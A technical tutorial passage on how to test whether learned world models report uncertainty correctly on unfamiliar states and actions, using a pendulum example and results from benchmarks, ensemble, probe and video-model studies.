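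What the fifth cell tests depends on the physics. On this pendulum the torque adds to gravity, so a model that has learned the two effects separately will predict the missing corner correctly, and its confidence there is justified. If the motor instead drove the pivot through a clutch that slipped only under hard pushes beyond 30 degrees, the remaining data would not reveal the slip. That combination would test whether the model reports uncertainty, because the separate effects of the action and the state would not determine the outcome.

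### How a model can ignore the action and still fit the data

Unseen pairings matter most when one controller produced all the recordings. Suppose a controller always brakes the pendulum, with a torque of −0.3 times the angular velocity. For swings that start within 60 degrees, this torque stays below 1 N·m. A model can then fit every recorded transition exactly with

angular acceleration = −0.3 × velocity − 9.81 × sin(angle)

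This equation does not contain the torque. The model includes the motor's effect in a term that looks like friction, and its training error is zero.

If the weight passes the bottom at 2 radians per second while the motor pushes it forwards at 0.6 N·m, it speeds up at 0.6 radians per second squared, but the model predicts that it slows down at the same rate. The recordings contain both this velocity and this torque, since the controller applies +0.6 N·m whenever the weight moves at −2 radians per second.

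*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) states the argument in general terms. If a policy chooses the action from the state, a = π(s), training constrains the model only at the pairs (s, π(s)). A predictor h(s) that ignores the action it receives and returns the outcome of the policy's usual action has zero error on those pairs. But if two familiar actions a and a′ have different effects in the same state, so that T(s, a) ≠ T(s, a′), h(s) must be wrong for at least one of them. Only a test that pairs familiar states with familiar actions the policy would not choose there can expose this error.

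More recordings from the same policy would not help the tester. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) score a model by how much its predictions improve when it receives the action, compared with averaging over the actions the policy might have chosen. They prove that this score cannot exceed the conditional mutual information I(A; S′ | S), which measures how much the action reveals about the next state when the current state is known. This is zero for the braking controller, because the state determines the action. A perfect model and the false-friction model would therefore both score zero on new recordings from that controller.

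Recordings of skilled operators come close to this case, because a skilled operator does much the same thing each time. For one of their simulated robot tasks, Bateman and colleagues added 500 episodes, collected to reveal the effects of different actions, to 3,000 demonstrations. In the resulting model's predictions, the gripper followed commands as faithfully as it did in those of a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

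### A benchmark built from recombined states and actions

Nam and colleagues turn the argument into a benchmark with two definitions:

- The *joint training support* contains every combination of state factors and action that occurs at some point in training. A state factor is one physical quantity, such as the position of a block.
- The *combinatorial space* contains every combination that can be assembled from values that each occur somewhere in training, whether or not they occur together.

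The test data must lie inside the combinatorial space and partly outside the joint training support, while the laws of motion stay the same. For the pendulum, the combinatorial space is the whole rectangle of angles and torques, and the removed corner is the part outside the joint support.

The benchmark adds eight new goals to four simulated tasks, with between one and three for each task. In Push-T, the block-pushing task that Fang and colleagues also used, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the new task Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. This requires only ordinary movement, but in directions the experts seldom took from the same positions.

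Three checks on each factor or small group of factors establish marginal coverage. At least 99% of test values must fall within the training range. At least 95% must be no further from the training mean than 99% of the training data are, with distance adjusted for correlations. At least 95% must also lie where the estimated density of training data exceeds its first percentile. Every factor passed, some narrowly (95.4% in one case). A fourth measurement estimates the density of whole combinations of action and state to find how many test cases lie in well-covered areas. For the robot arm, that figure is only a rough guide because the combinations have 33 dimensions, and density estimates are unreliable in so many.

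Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images and three that receive the true physical state, all trained only on the original tasks. The table shows one of each, LeWM and a state-based model with a similar predictor. Success is the share of episodes in which a planner using the model reached the goal. The last column is the prediction error on the new task divided by the error on the original.

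| New task (original) | LeWM success, original → new | State-based success, original → new | State-based error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free movement** | | | |
| TR-Route (TwoRoom) | 89% → 81% | 100% → 100% | 0.05 |
| Avoid-T (Push-T) | 85% → 27% | 93% → 100% | 1.2 |
| Avoid-Peg (Insert-Peg) | 27% → 28% | 74% → 92% | 1.5 |
| Cube-Hop (Cube) | 31% → 7% | 30% → 95% | 14 |
| **Contact with objects** | | | |
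| Stack-T (Push-T) | 85% → 46% | 93% → 71% | 476 |
| Push-T Antigoal (Push-T) | 85% → 57% | 93% → 81% | 52 |
| Extract-Peg (Insert-Peg) | 27% → 6% | 74% → 17% | 54 |
| Cube-Diagonal (Cube) | 31% → 27% | 30% → 19% | 940 |

With the true state as input, the model handled new goals that involved free movement but got worse on every one that involved contact. This is consistent with the results for the pendulum with and without the clutch. When effects add, a model can learn them separately and recombine them, but the effect of pushing a block depends on where the push lands. Nam and colleagues also prove a more general result. If each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs, and the model has learned how from data that cover those inputs jointly, then new combinations of the other inputs do not make its predictions worse. A tester can use this to decide which variables the data must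 cover jointly.

The large error ratios are less alarming than they look because the original errors were tiny. On Push-T, the state-based model's mean squared error was 0.000005, so a 476-fold increase brings it to only about 0.0024. Error can also rise without lowering the success rate. A third model, SMWM, learns partly by inferring which action was taken between two states. On Cube-Hop, its error rose 84-fold, but its success rate went from 73% to 75%.

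LeWM's collapse on Avoid-T is harder to attribute to the action. The state-based model handled the same task perfectly, and familiar positions of agent and block can combine into an image the encoder has never seen. The benchmark changes the combinations of state factors along with the actions, so it tests more than unseen state-action pairings. Some new goals may also be inherently harder, and without a model trained on them for comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop that explains. To isolate the action, a tester should start from recorded states and change only the next action given to the model.

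In a separate experiment on LeWM, Nam and colleagues held a recorded state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a set of nine, and measured how far the model's internal prediction moved. The prediction moved less where the expert's goal tightly constrained the expert's behaviour, which is where a shortcut that ignores the action would fit the data best. Some actions have little effect, so a small movement does not prove an error, but it shows where to compare predictions with the simulator. Shuffling the actions between recordings, described in "Getting a statement of uncertainty out of the model", is a less demanding version of the same check.

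### Minecraft with the action labels withheld

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested unseen pairings of action and state on a much larger model. Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, learned from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The game has three separate worlds: the Overworld, with forests, deserts and oceans; the Nether, which is filled with lava; and the End, with yellow blocks and black towers. The model trained on video from all three but received the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld. The test gave it actions in the Nether and the End and compared 16 generated frames, less than a second of play, with what really happened.

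Hafner and colleagues scored image similarity with PSNR, which compares images pixel by pixel, and SSIM, which compares their local structure. They set 0% at the result of a model trained without any actions and 100% at the result of a model trained with all of them. Dreamer 4 reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM, so most of what it had learned about the controls carried over to worlds where its training had not included them.

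This test was easier than the pendulum's missing corner. The training video showed players' actions in the Nether and the consequences. Only the record of which keys they pressed was missing, whereas removing a pendulum transition also removes its consequence. The video mattered, since in an earlier trial a model trained without any Nether footage produced poor results from Nether starting frames. Many controls, such as turning the camera, probably also work the same way in all three worlds. An average over all actions does not show how the model handled any that depend on local objects.

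The experiment measured accuracy but not stated uncertainty. A model could score 76% whether its stated uncertainty was higher in the Nether than in the Overworld or zero in both. Nam and colleagues likewise measured only prediction error and planning success. Either design would test whether the model recognises unfamiliar pairings if the tester also recorded an uncertainty score with each prediction.

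### Commands that are less new than they look

Motors often have a torque limit that the command does not show. If the pendulum's driver caps the torque at 1 N·m, a command of 2 produces the same motion as a command of 1, which the recordings already contain. A model that levels off at 1 would pass the "new action" cell, and a model that extrapolated correctly from the stated torque would fail it. If the training log contains commands of 2 that the driver cut to 1, a later test on a stronger motor would label 2 as familiar, although the training data does not include its real effect. Software that limits actions before they reach the model causes a similar problem, because the model receives the same number for both commands.

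The tester can fix this by recording the torque the motor actually applied and basing the labels on that. Where the command has no simple relation to the movement, the tester can choose actions by their results. For the five-motor arm in Insert-Peg, Nam and colleagues took candidate commands from the dataset, repeated each for five control steps from the same state, and noted where the hand ended up. They discarded commands that were unusually far from other recorded commands, which left only familiar ones. From these they picked nine whose end points formed an evenly spaced grid, so the actions had clearly different effects.

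A torque drawn at random between −1 and 1 N·m is always a familiar value, so random draws from that range don't test new values. They may not produce many new pairings of torque and state either. Over ten steps the random pushes largely cancel, leaving an average of about 0.18 N·m. If the torque changes every tenth of a second, a pendulum that starts at rest will typically still be swinging within about 10 degrees after ten seconds, so the test would never reach the hard pushes at high angles that the tester removed. Hansen and Wang likewise note that a random policy does not guarantee broad coverage of states and actions in training data.

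On a machine with many motors, random commands can instead be very unfamiliar as combinations. An expert moves the joints of an arm together, and choosing a random value for each joint independently breaks that coordination even though every value is ordinary. Corrupting recorded actions, as in the LucidWM tests covered under "A comparison of seventeen uncertainty scores", can produce anything from a familiar command to an extreme one. To check how unfamiliar an action is, the tester can put the state and applied action on comparable scales and apply the fixed distance threshold for states to the combination. Random actions that fall below the threshold belong in the baseline cell.

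## Getting a statement of uncertainty out of the model

The tester needs an *uncertainty score* for each prediction in the test cells. This is a number, read from the model or computed alongside it, that ought to be high when a user should not trust the prediction.

Wen and colleagues group the uncertainty scores in current world models by source: the spread of a single model's prediction, disagreement among several models, and measures of how familiar the input is. Their own method, which "A comparison of seventeen uncertainty scores" covers, estimates how much evidence supports each prediction. For large video models, some researchers now train a second network to predict the video model's errors. Any of these scores can stay low outside the training region, though for different reasons.

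### The spread of one prediction

The cheapest score comes from a model that outputs a probability distribution. For the pendulum, such a model might give the next angular velocity as a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the state and action. The score is σ. For each recorded outcome y, training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

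log σ + (y − μ)² ÷ 2σ²

The first term penalises a σ that is too large, and the second penalises one that is too small for the error. Many world models instead divide the next state into K categories and give each a probability p. The usual score is then the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one category has all the probability and log K when the probability is spread evenly.

Both scores, σ and entropy, come directly from the prediction, but training fits them only to the recorded transitions. At 150 degrees, outside that data, σ is whatever the fitted function gives, and it can be small even when the prediction is wrong. Entropy can also be low there, because a model can put nearly all its probability on one wrong category.

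A badly chosen loss can also make σ useless inside the training region. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot. Its code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises the squared distance between the sample and the recorded outcome. On average this loss equals (y − μ)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the world is. On artificial data with known noise, training with this loss gave a σ 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss above gave one within 2% of the true value. RWM-U's controller uses ensemble disagreement instead of σ, so the fault does not affect it. But a tester who used σ from the released model as the uncertainty score would underestimate the one-step prediction error by a factor of 1,827.

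Models that generate video usually don't output a σ. They turn random noise into a prediction, so a tester can run the same input with N different noise seeds and take the variance of the results. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) treats such samples as an ensemble, although they all come from the same trained weights. The variance therefore measures the spread of one model's predictions, and it is low if the model gives the same wrong answer for every seed. Monte Carlo dropout varies the predictions by switching off random parts of the network on each run. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses ten such runs. Both methods multiply the computation per prediction by the number of runs, but neither requires a second model.

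### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble consists of M models trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different samples of the recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for disagreement:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Here f_m is the prediction of member m, and μ is the average over the members. If each member also predicts a variance σ_m², the variance of the combined prediction has two parts:

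total variance = average of the σ_m² + variance of the members' means

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, so a tester should record them separately. A tester can also compare the members' whole distributions, as *IPD* (2026) does with a form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions.

A full ensemble takes M times as much computation to train and run. It also gives no warning when its members share the same mistake. Suppose five straight lines for the pendulum's gravity term are each fitted to 1,000 angles drawn at random from the recorded range. Their predictions at 150 degrees typically differ by about 0.005, but each is wrong by about 1.84. Replacing one line with a cubic curve, a multiple of the angle plus a multiple of its cube, makes the disagreement obvious. The cubic fits the recorded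 range even better than the lines do, but it gives −0.20 at 150 degrees, where the lines give 2.34. The members must be able to differ in their predictions outside the recorded range, and five copies of one design may not.

Singh makes the same point using a distinction from earlier work. Disagreement can at most measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, not *model inadequacy*, the error that remains because no setting of the parameters is right. All of the straight line's error is model inadequacy.

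Neural networks are more flexible than lines, so members trained from different starting weights can diverge more where there are no data. Designers often limit this divergence by having members share parameters to save computation. In RWM-U, the five members have 89% of their parameters in common. Singh tested the released model's one-step predictions from recorded states. Larger disagreement between members generally accompanied larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 20 stretches of walking, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the errors. The true value fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 16% of the time, compared with 68% for a correct Gaussian error bar.

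Singh trained ensembles and found that the squared error was 7.6 times what the members' disagreement implied when they shared a network, and 2.6 times when they were fully separate. The comparison uses only four stretches of walking by one robot with one gait, but it is still a reason to check the size of an ensemble's error bars, even on familiar inputs. If uncertainty scores are in the right order but the wrong size, they can still trigger an alarm, but a planner cannot use them to decide how far to keep a robot from a wall.

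The ranking can also fail outside the training region, although *UNIQ* (2026) describes ensemble variance as a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in unseen regions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured disagreement among five predictors that share a fixed image encoder, using a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 in situations produced by the task policy, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, in situations produced by random behaviour. A further experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either became less familiar. In the same study, however, disagreement remained informative for two other types of world model when the test included unfamiliar starts and actions, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. The section "When confidence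 returns during a long prediction" covers how disagreement behaves over many steps.

### From PETS to current practice

PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, combined the two scores by training several networks that each predicted a Gaussian. Two methods from 2020 used ensembles to keep an agent away from the model's errors when it learned from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO lowers the reward for any step about which the ensemble is uncertain. In the form given by *UNIQ*, the agent receives

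r(s, a) − λ × (spread of the ensemble's predictions)

where r is the ordinary reward and λ sets how much uncertainty costs. MOReL draws a line instead: where the members disagree too much, it treats the state as unknown and imposes a large penalty.

These methods are now mostly background, but ensembles are still used for smaller models that predict a robot's joint angles and velocities. RWM-U follows MOPO. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* gives five small output networks a shared base, trains each on its own sample of the data, and uses their disagreement to decide when to cut a rollout short. According to *IPD*, the variances predicted by Gaussian ensemble members can collapse or explode during training.

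Video models typically have billions of parameters, so training and running several copies is rarely practical. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, give this as the reason for training a single small network to predict errors. Hansen and Wang take their signals from the video model itself, without extra training.

### Distance from the training data

A distance score ignores the prediction and measures how unusual the input is. The simplest version is the mean distance to the k nearest training examples, the same measure that Fang and colleagues used to label episodes. A second version, the Mahalanobis distance, needs only the mean m and covariance matrix C of the training features:

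d² = (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the new input's feature vector. The formula gives less weight to differences along directions in which the training data vary a lot. A third version trains a network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is good on inputs like those in training and often poor on others, so its error serves as the score. None of the three methods requires changing the world model. The first needs a stored set of examples and a search through them for each prediction, while the others need only a small calculation.

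The distance scores that Wen and colleagues describe use features of the state but not the action, so they are useless in the "new action" and "unseen pairing" cells. A tester can check for this by changing the action while holding the state fixed and seeing whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the tester can recompute the distance using the state and action together.

A distance can also stay low because the model's internal features no longer distinguish familiar from unfamiliar states, as in the planning latent that Fang and colleagues examined. Even an accurate distance measures only how unusual an input is, so at 150 degrees it is the same for the straight line, which is badly wrong, and the fitted sine, which is right.

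Vakalis compared distance and disagreement as predictors of error. In the two types of model where disagreement scored 0.776 and 0.417, distance scored 0.521 and 0.140. Averaging the two scores with equal weight slightly improved the ranking for the first type of model in the study, but the same average made the ranking slightly worse than disagreement alone for the other two. A combination that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

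### Training a network to predict the errors

C3, the method by Mei and colleagues, turns uncertainty into a question with a yes or no answer. The video model works on a compressed version of each frame, which consists of many small patches, each described by several numbers. For each of these numbers, the question is whether the prediction lies within a set error ε of the true value:

|predicted − true| ≤ ε

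A second network, called a *probe*, takes the action and the features from the video model's second-to-last layer, and outputs the probability q that the answer is yes. The recordings supply the true answers for training. Training the probe does not alter the video model, and running it adds far less computation than an ensemble would. For a test, 1 − q can serve as the uncertainty score.

Mei and colleagues built three variants. The first uses a fixed ε. The second takes ε as an input, so a user can ask about different tolerances. The third gives the probability that the error falls in each of several ranges.

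The training loss has to reward honest probabilities, which not every loss does. Suppose that patches of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, and let y be 1 for an accurate patch and 0 otherwise. If the loss were the absolute difference |q − y|, answering 0.7 would cost 0.42 on average, and answering 1 would cost only 0.30. Training would push the probe towards false certainty. The *Brier score*, (q − y)², costs 0.21 on average for an answer of 0.7, 0.30 for an answer of 1, and 0.25 for an answer of 0.5. For any true probability p, the average is

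(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

so the best answer is always q = p. A loss for which no answer beats the true probability is a *proper scoring rule*, and it is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. The Brier score and cross-entropy, the log-likelihood loss for categories, are both strictly proper. C3 uses one or the other, and in a direct comparison they gave nearly the same results. The sampled squared error in RWM-U is not proper, since its best answer is σ = 0 whatever the noise.

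A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting the right probability on the data used to compute the loss. That data includes no patches from unfamiliar scenes, so the probe's answer on such a patch is itself an extrapolation. Mei and colleagues therefore limit their theoretical guarantee to the training distribution.

### Results within the Bridge data

The main tests use Bridge, a set of recordings of a real robot arm handling objects in 24 environments. On 110 test recordings, the probabilities were well calibrated, so about 80% of patches given a confidence of 0.8, for example, were accurate. The correlation between confidence and error, which should be negative, was −0.373 for the fixed-ε variant and −0.172 for the variable-ε one. The third variant had a positive correlation, so its confidence tended to rise with the error. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of large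 errors to learn from. When they restricted the analysis to smaller errors, the correlation became −0.130. On DROID, a more varied set of robot recordings, the correlation for the variable-ε variant was −0.149.

A probe can be well calibrated even if its confidence correlates only weakly with accuracy. If 90% of patches are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the inaccurate ones. C3 does better than that, but at these correlations many inaccurate patches will have higher confidence than accurate ones.

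The appendix compares C3 with the simpler method of generating each video several times and measuring the variance. The variance correlated with the error at 0.42, and C3's confidence correlated with it at −0.36. The signs differ because variance measures uncertainty, the opposite of confidence. The simpler method therefore tracked error slightly better, but C3 needs only one generation.

### Fifty trials in changed scenes

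To test C3 outside its training data, Mei and colleagues set up a real arm of the type used in Bridge in a toy kitchen. They changed the scene in five ways and recorded ten trajectories for each:

- unfamiliar objects in the background, such as computer accessories;
- different coloured lighting;
- more clutter;
- a new object to grasp, or one in a new position;
- a light object, such as a towel or a soft toy, attached to the gripper.

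They then gave the video model the robot's actual commands and compared the generated videos with the recordings.

The main text shows heat maps for one trajectory with a changed background and one with changed lighting. In both, the regions of high uncertainty coincide with visible faults in the video. The appendix adds heat maps for other conditions and a chart of stated confidence against actual accuracy in the changed scenes. Mei and colleagues describe the loss of calibration as very small. Next to the chart they give an average calibration error of 0.0998 and a maximum of 0.171, but they attribute these figures to an earlier section that does not contain them, so it is unclear whether the figures are for the changed scenes or the ordinary ones.

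The chart is better evidence than the heat maps, which show selected examples. But most patches in these videos have small errors, so a pooled average can look good while the few patches around the gripper are badly judged. The paper gives no separate results for the five changes and no AUROC for telling changed scenes from ordinary ones, although it claims that C3 can detect out-of-distribution inputs.

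The trial covers new starting states, but none of the five changes is a new command, so the "new action" cell of the test grid stays empty. The towel and the toys alter the gripper's appearance, and Mei and colleagues chose them so that they would not noticeably affect its motion. The probe receives the action as an input, so it could in principle respond to an unfamiliar one, but this experiment does not test whether it does.

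### Three ways a video model goes wrong

Hansen and Wang looked for warning signs that need no extra training and no knowledge of the true outcome. Their dataset, MMBench2, has 65,600 episodes from 210 simulated control tasks, or 427 hours of video with the action and reward recorded at every step. The episodes include expert play, random actions, deliberately corrupted expert actions and people playing by keyboard. The model trains on 200 of the tasks, and the other ten are new to it. Every task comes with a simulator, so a tester can obtain the true outcome of any action.

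The model has an encoder that compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics network that predicts the next code from the past codes and the action, and a decoder that turns codes back into images. Hansen and Wang describe a different kind of failure, which they call hallucination, for each stage:

- **Perceptual.** The code already misrepresents the scene before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places and draw the walls of a maze from training.
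- **Action-marginalised.** The prediction looks plausible but hardly depends on the action, like the false-friction pendulum.
- **Scene-diverging.** Over a longer rollout, something physically impossible happens, such as the reappearing ball in Pong.

They test for the second failure by shuffling the actions among the sequences in a batch. If the model uses its actions, its one-step error should rise. They count the actions as ignored when the error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times the error with the right ones. The check needs recordings but no simulator. A model that responds to actions incorrectly can still pass, because the ratio rises whenever the right actions give a lower error than the shuffled ones.

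### Three signals and a correction

The first signal is the *round-trip residual*. The model predicts a code ẑ, decodes it into an image, encodes the image again and measures the change:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

Decoding a code and re-encoding the result tends to change the code if the scene is garbled or invented, but should leave it nearly unchanged if the scene is familiar, even when that scene is the wrong outcome of the action. The residual could therefore be low when a model fails to account for a hard push and predicts an ordinary swing.

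The model generates a frame by starting from noise and refining its estimate of the next code in several steps. The second signal, *flow instability*, is the average distance the estimate moves between steps in the second half of this process. It stays low if the estimate settles quickly, even on a wrong answer. The third signal is the variance across N noise seeds, which has the weakness already described.

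All three signals rise when a lot is happening on the screen, whether or not the model is wrong. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by scene motion, their term for the typical change in the code from one frame to the next.

A test of whether the signals track error used 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Each rollout was scored by how much closer it came to the real video than a baseline that repeats the last frame. The rank correlation between this score and each signal was about −0.80, so rollouts with higher signals tended to be worse. The sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so this tested the signals only on familiar tasks.

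They also used AUROC, aggregated by task, to test how well each signal identified when the model ignored actions and when its rollouts did no better than repeating the last frame.

| Signal | Actions ignored | No better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected for motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across seeds, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
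| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The correction clearly helps, but in the last column scene motion alone, which contains no information about the model's uncertainty, does almost as well as the corrected signals and slightly better than the round-trip residual. The choice of baseline may explain this. When little moves, repeating the last frame is nearly perfect and hard to beat, so slow scenes are more likely to count as failures. Dividing by motion also gives slow scenes higher scores, so some of the agreement between signal and failure may come from the division. The correlation of −0.80 uses the same baseline. The signals outperform motion more clearly at detecting ignored actions. A tester who uses them should report the uncorrected signal and the motion alongside the corrected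 one, and measure error directly against the simulator.

### The ten unseen tasks

Before any further training, the model did very badly on the new tasks. The image quality of its rollouts was 12.4 decibels worse than that of simply repeating the last frame, which is a very large gap, while on ten familiar tasks it was 3.0 decibels better. The shuffled-action ratio was 1.12 on the new tasks, just above the limit for ignored actions, and 1.59 on the familiar ones. The average round-trip residual, corrected for motion, was nearly three times as high on the new tasks (3.860) as on the familiar ones (1.325), so it rose where the model failed, as a useful warning signal should.

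That comparison is between two averages, each over ten tasks. Hansen and Wang give no figures for the other two signals on the new tasks, and no correlation or AUROC that would show whether the residual picks out the worst predictions on those tasks. One of their experiments is a reason to be cautious about the residual. They continued training only the dynamics network, on recordings of random actions in the new tasks. The rollouts improved slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 decibels worse than the baseline, but the average residual rose from 3.77 to 4.17. The encoder and decoder had not changed and still reproduced the new scenes poorly, so the residual may mostly have reflected that fault.

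The residual was still useful for deciding what to record next. Hansen and Wang had a planner seek out situations where it was high, collected 50 episodes per task this way, and trained the whole model on them. Planning with the resulting model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.228 with the same number of random-action episodes and 0.362 with expert episodes. For this purpose, the residual only had to lead the planner to regions where the model was weak. To serve as a warning, it would also have to separate good predictions from bad ones within the new tasks. A tester could measure this sequence by sequence, because MMBench2 includes the tasks' simulators.

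## Running the trials and scoring doubt against error

After choosing an uncertainty score, the tester runs trials in each of the five test cells. Each trial records the model's uncertainty and its actual error for every prediction. The tester then checks whether the two rise together and whether the uncertainty is large enough.

### Running one trial

On a simulated pendulum, a trial in the "new start" cell goes like this:

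1. Put the simulator in the chosen state, for example at rest at 150 degrees, and save a copy of its full state.
2. Apply the chosen torques and record the angle and velocity after every step.
3. Give the model the same start and the same torques, and record its predictions and uncertainty scores.
4. Subtract the predictions from the recorded values. Divide each difference by how much that variable typically varies in the training data, so that errors in angle and velocity are on the same scale.

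The tester fixes the torques in advance so that the model and the simulator receive the same ones. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, called closed-loop, in which a policy chooses each action from the model's own predictions. They note that many models that look strong when predicting from a true history degrade sharply in closed loop. But a wrong prediction can also change the policy's next action, so a closed-loop result mixes prediction errors with differences in the actions taken.

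Yu and colleagues also separate two quantities that are often hard to tell apart in recorded data. One is the probability of an outcome given the history, P(outcome | history). The other is P(outcome | history, do(actions)), where "do" means that the tester imposes the actions instead of leaving them to whatever behaviour produced the recordings. Measuring the second requires running several action sequences from the same restored start. Large video collections rarely contain such runs, but a tester can generate any number of them from a saved simulator state.

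A real machine can't be restored to a saved state, so the tester can instead hold the weight at 150 degrees with a latch, measure the angle just before release, and give the model the measured value. Repeating the same release ten times shows how much the outcomes vary without any deliberate change. If they vary by half a degree, an error of half a degree is not evidence against the model.

### Mistakes in restarting a simulator

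Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, restarted small video games thousands of times to check agents that predict a distribution of future reward for each action. These agents predict reward rather than the next state, but the restarting procedure is the same. Two mistakes in that procedure each produced a convincing wrong answer.

Copying a simulator usually copies its random-number generator too, so every restart replays the same "random" future and a random environment looks deterministic. In Prasad's first attempt, this made all of the agents' stated risk look false. The only clue was that a game with randomly appearing objects kept repeating itself. Giving each copy a new random seed prevents this.

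The other mistake was using too few restarts. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and the apparent difference shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 200 runs per sample, Prasad's measure of difference averaged about 0.07 when there was no real difference, and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 therefore led to two thirds of the agents' claims about risk being confirmed, all because of noise. The final version used 2,000 runs and set the cut-off by splitting the runs of a single action in half and comparing the halves. It confirmed none of the 735 claims made by the main type of agent.

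A result of zero could also mean that the test was too weak to confirm anything. To rule this out, Prasad built a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chose between a sure reward and a gamble of known size. The same procedure confirmed the risk in 143 of 147 states, and the other four contained no gamble. A tester of dynamics models can do a similar check by adding a little noise to the true error and analysing the result as if it were an uncertainty score. If the analysis works, it should show that this score is nearly perfect and that random numbers are useless.

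### Scoring the first step separately

An unseen action soon leads to unseen states, so only the first step of a trial is certain to belong to its test cell. The tester should report the first step separately and the later steps in order.

The error measured at the first step has to include a variable that the action changes quickly. If the model predicts the effect of a hard push wrongly, the predicted angle is still almost right after a tenth of a second, but an error of 1 radian per second squared in the acceleration has already put the predicted velocity off by 0.1 radians per second. An error measure based on the angle alone could miss the fault.

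Later steps also add less evidence than the same number of independent steps would. *CondUQ* (2026) measured the error in the block's orientation at each step of LeWM's five-step predictions in the block-pushing task. The errors were more spread out at later steps and positively correlated across steps, so a prediction that was off early tended to stay off. If every pair of steps had a correlation of 0.5, an average over five steps would be about as informative as an average over 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.7, independent steps.

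However, errors do not always build up steadily. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn inside a model trained on fixed recordings. They saw errors spike, after which a rollout could return to valid states. Scoring only the final step would miss such a spike.

### A control for every trial

Uncertainty can rise for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as the time since the start or the amount of movement. Each trial therefore needs a matching trial from the "both familiar" cell that is similar on these factors.

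Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen methods of detecting faults, such as sensor noise or a stuck motor, in simulated robots and games. They let each episode run normally for a third of its length, then introduced a fault. Each method's scores drift even in runs without a fault, because some phases of an episode, such as those with contacts, are harder to predict. Comparing scores from before and after the fault would therefore mix this drift with the fault's effect.

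So they matched each faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same random seed, and compared the two at the same step. The drift is common to both, so it cancels. To measure what an uncontrolled analysis would have reported, they labelled the last two thirds of each fault-free run as faulty. Eight of the fifteen methods "detected" the non-existent fault. In an earlier evaluation of theirs, one method had an AUROC of 0.90 without matching and 0.54 with it.

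The twins are matched in time but may differ in how much they move, since a fault can speed a machine up or slow it down. They also need to be matched for motion, because scores like those of Hansen and Wang rise with movement whether or not the model is wrong. With the pendulum, this can be done by choosing the release angles. The sine of 150 degrees equals the sine of 30 degrees, so a weight released from rest at either angle starts with the same acceleration, about 4.9 radians per second squared, and moves almost the same distance in the first step. If the uncertainty is higher at 150 degrees, the difference cannot be due to motion.

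Every start from 120 to 150 degrees has such a partner between 60 and 30 degrees. Between 80 and 120 degrees, gravity pulls harder than anywhere in the recordings. The closest partner for these starts is a release from 60 degrees, where the pull is at most 13% weaker. In the "new action" cell, a torque of 2 N·m on a weight hanging at rest gives an acceleration of 2. A familiar torque of 1 N·m gives the same acceleration when the weight is released 6 degrees to one side and the motor pushes it towards the bottom.

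These matches hold for the first step only. A weight falling from 150 degrees soon moves faster than any recorded swing, so no familiar trial matches it. For later steps, the tester can group trials by amount of motion and compare them within each group. The tester can also score the amount of motion alone as if it were an uncertainty score. If the model's uncertainty score does no better than motion, the tester has no evidence that it responds to anything else.

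Mittag and colleagues chose the strength of each fault from its effect on the machine, before looking at any detector's results, and a tester should choose the angles and torques in the same way. The tester can also adapt the study's check with fault-free runs by splitting the familiar trials at random into two groups, labelling one "new", and confirming that the AUROC is close to 0.5.

### Repeating over training seeds

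Models trained from different random initial weights can diverge outside the training region, so the tester should repeat the trials on several of them. Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents per environment and treated each agent, with its own recordings and detectors, as a single observation. They did not count episodes or time steps as independent observations, because steps from the same agent share its peculiarities.

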